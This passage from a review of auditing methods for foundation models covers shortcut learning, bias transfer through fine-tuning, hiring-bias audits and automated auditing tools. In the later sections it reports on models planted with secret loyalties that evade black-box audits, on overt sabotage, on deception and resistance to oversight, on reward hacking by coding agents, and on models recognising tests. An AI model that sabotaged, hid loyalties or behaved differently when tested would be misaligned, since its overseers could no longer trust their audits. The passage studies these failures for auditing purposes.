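R(k, k′) is the part of the similarity attributed to neuron k in the first image and neuron k′ in the second, and z(j, k) is the contribution of neuron j in the layer below to neuron k. Researchers can get the same result faster by running ordinary LRP on each image once for every number in the embedding, multiplying each pixel's share in one image by each pixel's share in the other, and adding up the products for each pair of pixels over all the numbers in the embedding.

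Suppose each X-ray has only two regions, the printed text and the lungs, and each embedding has two numbers. The first image has the embedding (4, 1) and the second (2, 2), so their similarity is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. In the first image, LRP attributes 3 of the 4 to the text and the rest to the lungs, and it attributes all of the second number to the lungs. In the second image, it attributes the first 2 to the text and the second 2 to the lungs. The text in both images accounts for 3 × 2 = 6 of the 10 points. The first image's lungs paired with the second image's text account for 2, and the lungs in both images account for the last 2. Real images have too many pixels to show every pair, so the team grouped pixels into patches and drew lines between the patches that contributed most.

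For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the lines connected text-like annotations. PubMedCLIP correctly identified the images as similar, but mostly by matching the text.

This passes directly into the detector, whose output is a weighted sum of the new image's similarities to the training images, plus a constant:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ y(x, xᵢ) + θ

If the similarities depend on text, the diagnosis does too. Running LRP on the detector itself also highlighted annotations. Most of the negative training images came from the NIH and had similar markings in the upper right corner. The negative images from GitHub had different markings, which is probably why the detector so often classified them as positive.

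The experiment doesn't establish how much of the 40% is due to PubMedCLIP. Every positive image came from GitHub, so any model would have gained by recognising the source, and the team didn't build the same detector on another base model for comparison. BiLRP is also an approximation, because it essentially treats the network's calculations as linear around the given input (*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, 2025). Someone still has to look at the pictures and notice that the highlighted part is irrelevant.

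BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the team works, says in its article *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. That is likely, because CLIP has the same flaw. But PubMedCLIP's extra training, like CLIP's original training, consisted of matching images to captions, which could have strengthened the reliance or even produced it.

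### Logos on trucks

In a second experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues compared four base models: CLIP, two models that learn from images without captions (SimCLR and Barlow Twins), and a network trained on labelled images. On top of each, they trained one simple classifier to distinguish eight kinds of truck and another to distinguish sixteen kinds of fish.

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. The team therefore added a similar logo to all 400 test images of trucks. BiLRP had also shown that all three base models responded to people holding fish, so the team tested fish photographs with and without people. They weighted the photographs with people so that a person's presence no longer indicated the kind of fish. The table gives accuracy in percent.

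| Base model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy because of the logo. In more than half of its errors, it mistook other trucks for garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. The evidence on fish is weaker. Barlow Twins did much worse on photographs with people than on those without, but SimCLR did equally badly on both, so people may not be the reason for SimCLR's drop.

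The training methods may explain these flaws. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two random crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle usually appears in both crops, while a logo in the corner often gets cut off. Reading text or recognising a face helps CLIP find the right caption. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the flaws come less from the data than from the way the models learn. The comparison can't fully separate the effects of the data and the training method, because CLIP also learned from different images.

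They then tried to repair CLIP by going into one of its early layers and removing the feature maps (the outputs of individual image filters) that responded most strongly to text. With five removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on those with logos. Removing twenty lowered both to 81.2%. This is an impressive result for such a small change, but the team tested it only on trucks. The repair would presumably harm an application that has to read road signs. The preprint reports no repair of PubMedCLIP.

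The preprint also describes a flaw that stayed hidden until the images improved. PatchCore, a system that uses a pretrained image network to find defects in factory products, scored an F1 of 0.92. Switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removed some fine-grained noise, lowered the score to 0.85. Blurring the images before they reached the network raised it to 0.96.

### When a flaw survives fine-tuning

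The truck and X-ray classifiers left the base model unchanged, but many developers fine-tune it. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, gave the general problem its name. They define catastrophic inheritance as the harm that biased pretraining data do to later applications:

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

The base model f results from the pretraining data D_up, the network M and the pretraining method A_up. The harm g also depends on the application's own data D_down and the adaptation method A_down. This formula is a useful list of what could matter, but it can't be used to make predictions. The examples given for it include both inherited flaws and new damage. One finding is that fine-tuned models have about a 50% chance of inheriting certain security weaknesses. Another is that fine-tuning on only ten examples can undo a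 model's safety training, but this damage comes from the new data, not the base model.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, varied the application's data and the method of adaptation. They begin with a model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each fine-tuning example changes the weights in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) x

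where x is the input, σ(w·x) the model's prediction and y the correct label. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. A base model that has learned to associate yellow squares with dogs will still do so after fine-tuning on images without yellow squares.

Real networks behaved similarly. The team added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and pretrained a network on it. After adapting the network to other tasks, they put the square on test images and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The flaw transferred when they retrained only the last layer, and to a lesser extent when they fine-tuned the whole network. The number of squares in the pretraining data didn't predict how strongly the flaw transferred, so an inspector can't dismiss a cue just because it is rare.

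The team then placed the squares on the fine-tuning images at random, so the squares no longer indicated the label. This removed the flaw when the whole network was fine-tuned, but did not fully remove it when only the last layer was. Kauffmann and colleagues trained only a final classifier, so their experiments used the kind of adaptation that is less effective at removing flaws.

Cues that were more natural also transferred. A network pretrained on faces of mostly old men and young women still tended to classify men as old after Salman and colleagues retrained its last layer on a balanced set. Their most realistic test used unaltered pretraining data. Models trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls. The team fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, none of them tennis balls. Yellow circles still shifted its predictions, while a model trained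 only on CIFAR-10 was not sensitive to them.

Experiments on language models from the same period gave different results. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to guess occupations from online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model's biases by adding noise, applying a debiasing algorithm at different strengths, or replacing all its weights with random ones.

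Debiasing the base model barely changed the applications. With or without it, the occupation model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Models with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as pretrained ones (a correlation of 0.93), although they were less accurate.

Most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. When the base model's bias was greatly reduced, the ratio changed by only 0.5%. The base model mattered more for toxic comments than for biographies. When its negative associations with a group increased greatly, there were 3.7% more false alarms, compared with 6.3% more for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data.

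When Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data, the pattern of bias stayed nearly the same. Changing the fine-tuning data made a difference only for models without pretraining, and not in every case. The researchers point out that resampling changes how often words occur together but not the sentences around them. Pretraining therefore made the later correction fail, an effect that wasn't visible in the base model's bias score.

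Reducing bias in a base model can also reduce it in the applications built on that model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a language model on one task with a penalty for bias, and then on the final task without the penalty. The final model kept some of the reduction in bias. Developers now use much larger language models and often adapt them with a prompt, which changes none of their weights, so the result may not hold for these models.

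### Bias inside the model and bias in its decisions

To check a base model once and for all for social bias, a systematic difference in how it treats or portrays groups of people, an inspector would need a score that predicts what happens in applications. For years the most common candidate was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which applies to embeddings of single words. For a word w and two lists of words, such as male terms A and female terms B, it computes

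s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

It then adds up s for one group of words, such as career words, and subtracts the total for another, such as family words. A high score means career words lie closer to male terms.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems built on them, using hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They increased or reduced the bias in the embeddings, then used each version to build systems for resolving pronouns or detecting hate speech. The WEAT score, a measure of bias in embeddings, correlated fairly well with bias in the finished system in a few conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative.

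Part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists drawn from the application tests. The internal score then tracked bias in pronoun resolution, but still not in hate-speech detection. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation for a different internal score, but the correlation vanished when measured on another dataset. An internal score seems to work best when the inspector builds it from the application's own test, but in that case it would be simpler to test the application directly.

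More recent studies have looked at prompted models. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male. They used the same measure outside the application, with plain next-word prediction, and inside it, with a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also left the pattern almost unchanged in the two models they checked.

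These correlations describe the pattern of bias, not its size, and would still have been perfect if every occupation's bias had halved. In the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22% in plain prediction to 10% with a prompt. The prompted task is also very close to the internal one, so strong transfer is unsurprising. Prompts meant to remove the bias were unreliable. The best established method reduced it from 27% to 6% in a small Llama model but hardly changed the pattern in Mistral and Falcon, and some other methods made the small Llama model slightly more biased.

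In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) found much less transfer in eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model first divided 100 points among levels of social status for each of a set of Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Gemini gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, and seven of the eight models showed a clear difference. The models then scored made-up candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the name differing between versions of a profile. For five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less certain, but none showed a large advantage for elite surnames.

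The correlation between association and decision was 0.2, which means little with eight models and almost no decision bias to predict. The small size of the effects is more informative. The association test also did not detect that Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores to candidates with any surname than to candidates with no name, with the largest reduction for rare surnames.

The two studies are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In the decision test, every profile contained relevant evidence. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared sentences with and without such evidence. When prompted, the largest Llama model had a bias of 17% when the pronoun could refer to either occupation, but only 3% when the sentence made the answer clear. Internal associations may matter most when an application has little other information, such as when it sorts people based on a name and a few words. If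 so, inspectors should test applications on their least informative inputs.

### Different models, same mistakes

A company could use several base models so that one catches another's errors, but this works only if they fail on different inputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on a question from one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

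In a hiring simulation, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, the share would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the overlap in rejections is harmless, because good recruiters would also reject many of the same unsuitable applicants.

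*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that random choice is a poor baseline for the multiple-choice questions too. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent and all questions equally hard, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. But if both score 95% on an easy half and 45% on a hard half, the figure is about 70%, even if the models are unrelated. A tempting wrong answer will also lead unrelated models to the same mistake.

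When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question and answer option, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a flaw shared by all the models would make the affected questions look hard. The team showed this with OpenAI's models, which appeared almost unrelated when analysed alone, but not after the team added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right.

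*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. This doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Whatever the cause, a second model that makes the same mistakes gives an inspector only a weak check on the first.

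### What to test once and what to repeat

An inspector can use BiLRP, or add suspect features to ordinary inputs, to search a base model once for irrelevant features that strongly affect its embeddings. Everyone who builds on the model can then use the list. For example, someone building a COVID detector on CLIP who knew that it responds to text could cover the annotations and see whether the diagnoses changed. If no application needs a feature, it also makes sense to repair the base model, since otherwise every developer has to deal with the feature separately.

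An application can be biased even if its base model passes these tests, because the fine-tuning data may introduce bias. Developers therefore need to compare each application's error rates across groups and data sources, and should repeat the comparison when they change the fine-tuning data, the prompt or the input processing. A company that uses a second model to check the first has to measure how often both are wrong on the same case, using its own cases.

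Application developers can use the list from the base model to choose which cues to try first. If they retrained only the last layer, they should try every cue on the list, even if they balanced their own data. If they fine-tuned the whole network, they should worry most about cues that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

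## What behavioural tests can find

A developer who suspects that a model relies on some cue can test this without seeing the model's weights or training data. Behavioural tests use only inputs and outputs, so anyone who can prompt the model can run them. Auditors call this kind of access "black-box".

### Counterfactual pairs

Most of these tests use counterfactual pairs. The tester writes two inputs that differ only in one detail, such as the name on a job application, and compares the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance, the change caused the difference. The tester may still not know what the model responded to, because few attributes can be changed without changing others. A name that suggests an applicant's race, for example, may also suggest their social class.

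Pairs can also show whether a model responds to a detail that should change its answer. In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A model that answers "drive" may have understood this, or it may favour driving as the cautious option. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by changing the errand. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" is ignoring the errand.

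They wrote 100 pairs of this kind, had volunteers check them, and scored ten models by

S = P(cautious option, when needed) − P(cautious option, when not needed)

A model that always chooses the cautious option gets a paired score of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 chose that option every time it was needed, the best result of the ten models, but it also did so in 18% of the trials where it wasn't needed, and its paired score ranked fourth. GPT-5.4 chose it in 92% of the trials where it was needed and 31% of those where it wasn't. The volunteers' figures were 96% and 10%, but these look better than they should because the team kept only scenarios on which most volunteers agreed. Testing only the scenarios that needed caution would have overstated the performance of all ten models.

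### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use a prompt's grammar as a shortcut. If most training questions built like "Where is Paris located?" ask for a country, a model can learn to name a country whenever a prompt has the same sequence of adverbs, verbs and nouns.

To create such a correlation, they took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a database based on Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The sentences said only that one thing was associated with another, so their wording didn't indicate the kind of fact. The team fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. They then tested the models on five versions of each pattern, first with the kind of fact that belonged to it and then with facts from another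 subject, such as countries in the pattern for genres.

The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers. The questions about Paris illustrate each change, but the test itself used statements.

| Version | Illustration | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms, same grammar | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
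| Antonyms, same grammar | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact training wording, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the pattern came from another subject. The two smaller models lost 0.41 and 0.51, so the larger model was no safer. The high score on antonyms suggests that the meaning of the sentence had little influence, although this evidence is weakened by some antonyms that cancel out. For example, one test sentence said that two things "lack a superficial detachment", which still means they are connected. The low score on random words shows that grammar alone was rarely enough and the sentence had to make some sense.

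The wording in the training data was neutral, so the pattern was the models' main clue to which fact to give. When the team put Catalonia into the pattern for types of thing, a model answered "province" instead of "Spain", which is reasonable given what it had learned. The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut and apply it to new wording, but not how strongly they learn it from ordinary training data.

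Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. They didn't know which patterns each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a pattern as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. Then they compared the two groups on reworded versions. When the task was to judge the sentiment of tweets and the rewording used synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar patterns and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44.

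The method itself probably causes part of that drop, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close synonym too, whatever the reason for the first failure. The researchers could confirm that OLMo-2-7B had trained on the tasks, but they couldn't confirm this for the other models, and they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

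Llama-4-Maverick gave mixed results. On questions from a version of SNLI, it scored about the same on familiar and unfamiliar patterns (0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms). It also scored above chance on the antonyms and random words, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that it had memorised the examples rather than learned the patterns. On the tweets, its score stayed at 0.33 with synonyms, fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with antonyms, and rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with paraphrases. The tweet scores are all multiples of a sixth or a ninth, so they may be based on only a handful of tweets, too few to show whether this model uses the shortcut.

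### Social bias in hiring decisions

Auditors of social bias use the same kind of pair. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) varied the dialect of a text instead of stating the speaker's race. The models' judgements were more favourable when a prompt named the speaker's race than when the dialect only implied it, so a test with explicit labels would have missed much of the prejudice.

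Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a method economists have long used to test human employers. They took 6,006 real US job postings and wrote four pairs of made-up applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They gave each of 14 models one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

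GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points economists found in a field experiment at 108 large US companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training meant to make models fairer reversed the bias. This is a guess, because they had only one model from 2023 and no access to how any of the models were trained.

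The average gap also understates how often the name affected individual decisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the name changed the decision in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average, leaving a gap of three points, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of their name.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White names and those of other groups remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 points and could plausibly have been zero. The order of the list mattered at least as much as any group difference.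 Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average.

This null result is believable for hiring, where Vohra and Ravikiran collected enough extra rankings to rule out a penalty as large as one reported by an earlier study of charitable aid. They couldn't rule out one that large in lending or triage. To see how small a bias they could detect, they planted artificial biases in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.5 places as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.1 from zero.

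Bias in hiring also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes tests of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models in which anti-bias prompts seemed to work. When the researchers added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), non-White candidates had an advantage when the job advertisement used inclusive language and a disadvantage when it used language about cultural fit. The average bias over both kinds of advertisement could therefore be near zero. The prompts in Gao and colleagues' audit gave only the company, job title, place and date, so the audit couldn't detect either effect.

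### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model accepts about half of all applicants, and an auditor wants to detect a gap of two percentage points between two groups. If the auditor uses different, independent applications for each group, the number needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / g²

where p is the acceptance rate and g is the gap. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With p = 0.5 and g = 0.02, n is 9,800, so the auditor needs nearly 20,000 prompts in total. A gap of one point would take four times as many.

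Pairs are more efficient because most of the variation between applications affects both halves equally. Only the pairs with two different answers carry information about the gap. If their share is q, the number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / g²

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of prompt pairs. At that rate, about 1,100 pairs (2,200 prompts instead of 20,000) are enough to detect a two-percentage-point gap. At Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 15%, detecting the same gap takes about 3,000 pairs.

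This covers one attribute in one task. Checking 20 attributes in 50 tasks would take about 1.1 million pairs at the lower rate. Even if the model had no bias, about 50 of the 1,000 tests would raise a false alarm, and a stricter threshold would require more pairs. A company can afford to send that many short prompts. Writing realistic prompts for 50 tasks is harder, and reusing a few with new names isn't a substitute, because the results may hold only for those prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40,726 requests but only 12 basic applications in each field.

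### Automated auditors

Language models can now write the tests themselves. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that does this. A person writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to explore, and an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can send messages, invent software tools and their results, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. The first study tested 14 models with 111 seeds and found cases of deception, resistance to oversight and help with misuse.

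Petri is for exploring, while Anthropic's second tool, Bloom, is for measuring. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's four stages. A model reads a description of one behaviour, thinks up situations that might bring it out, acts them out with the target, and scores the results from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, so nobody can say what share of them these tools find. Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten quirks, then ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its normal version. Bloom told them apart for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often. This is a good result for measurement, but Bloom had a description of each quirk, so the result is little evidence of whether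 it can find unexpected ones.

Auditors have found some deliberately planted behaviours and missed others. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, without accusing two harmless ones. But in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Petri couldn't distinguish models with a secret loyalty from normal ones, and other black-box methods detected none of them until the auditors learned whom the models were loyal to.

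The scores also depend on which model conducts the conversations (the auditor) and which model rates them (the judge). Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human ratings of 40 transcripts, and scores from the best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings. Changing the auditor mattered more. For a quirk that made the target increasingly peppy, GPT-5 found a difference of about one point between the altered and normal models, while other auditors found about six.

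In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in Petri. They tested coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround when a programming task was impossible. They ran about 20 conversations for each combination of auditor, target and instructions. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score in one combination from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. Giving it transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised the average in another from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase remained when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract, which suggests the auditor mainly needed a better idea of what to try. A low Petri score may therefore mean only that the auditor was bad at provoking the behaviour.

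These tools are also poorly suited to detecting small biases. The judge reads one transcript at a time, and a single rejection looks the same whether or not the applicant's name influenced it. Auditors could use a model to suggest which attributes to vary and then run thousands of pairs on the best suggestions, but neither tool does this by default.

### When models recognise the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and counterfactual pairs are easy to recognise if it sees both halves. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, and the models ranked the four candidates equally every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models said in 89% of cases that it was a test of fairness or bias.

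The models also ranked candidates equally when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, and equal ranks are correct for identical applications, so these results are not evidence that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the applications also differed in quality. Only 2% of the models' own explanations called these fairness tests. The figure rose to 70% when the researchers offered a list of possible purposes. But it was 74% for similar requests with no difference between groups, so the list itself had suggested the answer.

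In an automated audit, the auditor invents a whole situation, so there is more to disguise. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), developers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models said they were in a test. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about those cases. The more realistic scenarios also had subtler temptations, which some models missed, so they never faced the choice the test was about.

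Later tools test models under more realistic conditions. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Petri's third version can run the target model with its real instructions and software. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a real coding session, which the auditor then continues. The beginning of the test is therefore realistic, but the auditor still has to invent what comes next.

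### The dispute over black-box access

The audits above cover only attributes chosen in advance. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is a basic weakness of testing from outside. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones will cause trouble. They can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Outputs also reveal little about a flaw's cause, and the model's explanation of a decision is often not the real reason.

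Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's weights, internal activity, training data and documentation, and to the developer's own test results. OpenAI needed this kind of inside information to trace its goblins. Companies worry that such access would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could analyse a model through an interface that never releases the weights, work on the company's premises, or accept confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors.

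In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue for black-box tests. An auditor can't tell from training data and code alone how a model will behave, as D'Amour and colleagues' retrained classifiers showed. Black-box tests use prompts to check the model that people will use. They also reveal few of the developer's secrets, cost little, and still work when the developer changes the design. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for an audit, but accept that some audits need more, such as those that must establish what the developers intended.

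They overstate one advantage when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, since a model may act differently when it recognises a test. They also propose treating an audit as a statistical test, but if auditors presume that a system complies with the rules until the evidence shows otherwise, a small audit favours the developer. With 1,000 independent prompts per group, an auditor would miss the two-point gap from the earlier calculation about 85% of the time.

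The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. When the attribute and task are known, an auditor can measure the bias directly with prompts, and inspecting the weights would add little. Casper and colleagues are right about shortcuts that nobody suspects, because the auditor first needs some other source of ideas about what to vary.

Outsiders can rarely do more than prompt a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, training data and internal test results as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's goodwill. Outsiders also get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't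 define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and would accept black-box access with minimal information for minor updates and models that pose little risk.

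## What looking inside the model reveals, tested on planted flaws

Auditors who have a model's weights can look for suspicious cues in its internal activity as well as in its answers. Their methods, like behavioural tests, are hard to score on ordinary models because nobody has a full list of the flaws. A highlighted hospital marker may be a real shortcut or a false alarm, and if a method highlights nothing, the model may be sound or the method may have missed the problem.

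Researchers therefore plant flaws by training a model on data with an artificial cue or fine-tuning it to behave oddly, and then check that the flaw is there. They can then count how often a method finds the flaw and how often it wrongly flags a model without it. Language-model researchers often call the altered models "model organisms", a term from biology.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known flaw that nobody had planted. The paper compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. Heatmaps made with LRP, the method that BiLRP extends to pairs of images, highlighted the horse and its rider for the first classifier, a neural network. For the second, an older kind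 of model called a Fisher vector classifier, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark naming their source. Cutting out the watermark greatly weakened the model's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

Reading heatmaps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. The team's method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts them automatically. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size and groups similar ones together. To decide the number of groups, it links each heatmap to those most like it and calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the pattern of links. With four completely separate groups, the first four eigenvalues are zero and the fifth is larger. Real groups overlap a little, so SpRAy looks for the first big jump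 from one eigenvalue to the next.

SpRAy found four groups for the older model's horses. One was for horses with riders, one was for hurdles and other riding scenery, and two were for the watermark, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A person still had to look at each group and recognise the watermark.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut that the team had missed when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepted only square images, so the team had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

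The method also works in simple tests with planted cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and the rest of the digits are white. The heatmaps for the zeros fall into two groups, one for colour and one for shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports a similar split for models that had learned a colour cue. But the split depends on the cue being in only some of the images. If every zero had been red, the heatmaps would probably have formed a single group, and the user would have had to realise that the whole group was wrong.

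### When nobody suspects the cue

The watermark was easy to recognise once highlighted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each cue appeared only in images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

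The researchers checked that a model had learned the cue by adding it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as flawed if the cue moved more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

When the tag was in the image, heatmaps of both flawed and sound models highlighted it. The table shows how closely the simplest kind of heatmap matched an ideal one that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and unrelated images usually score far below 0.1.

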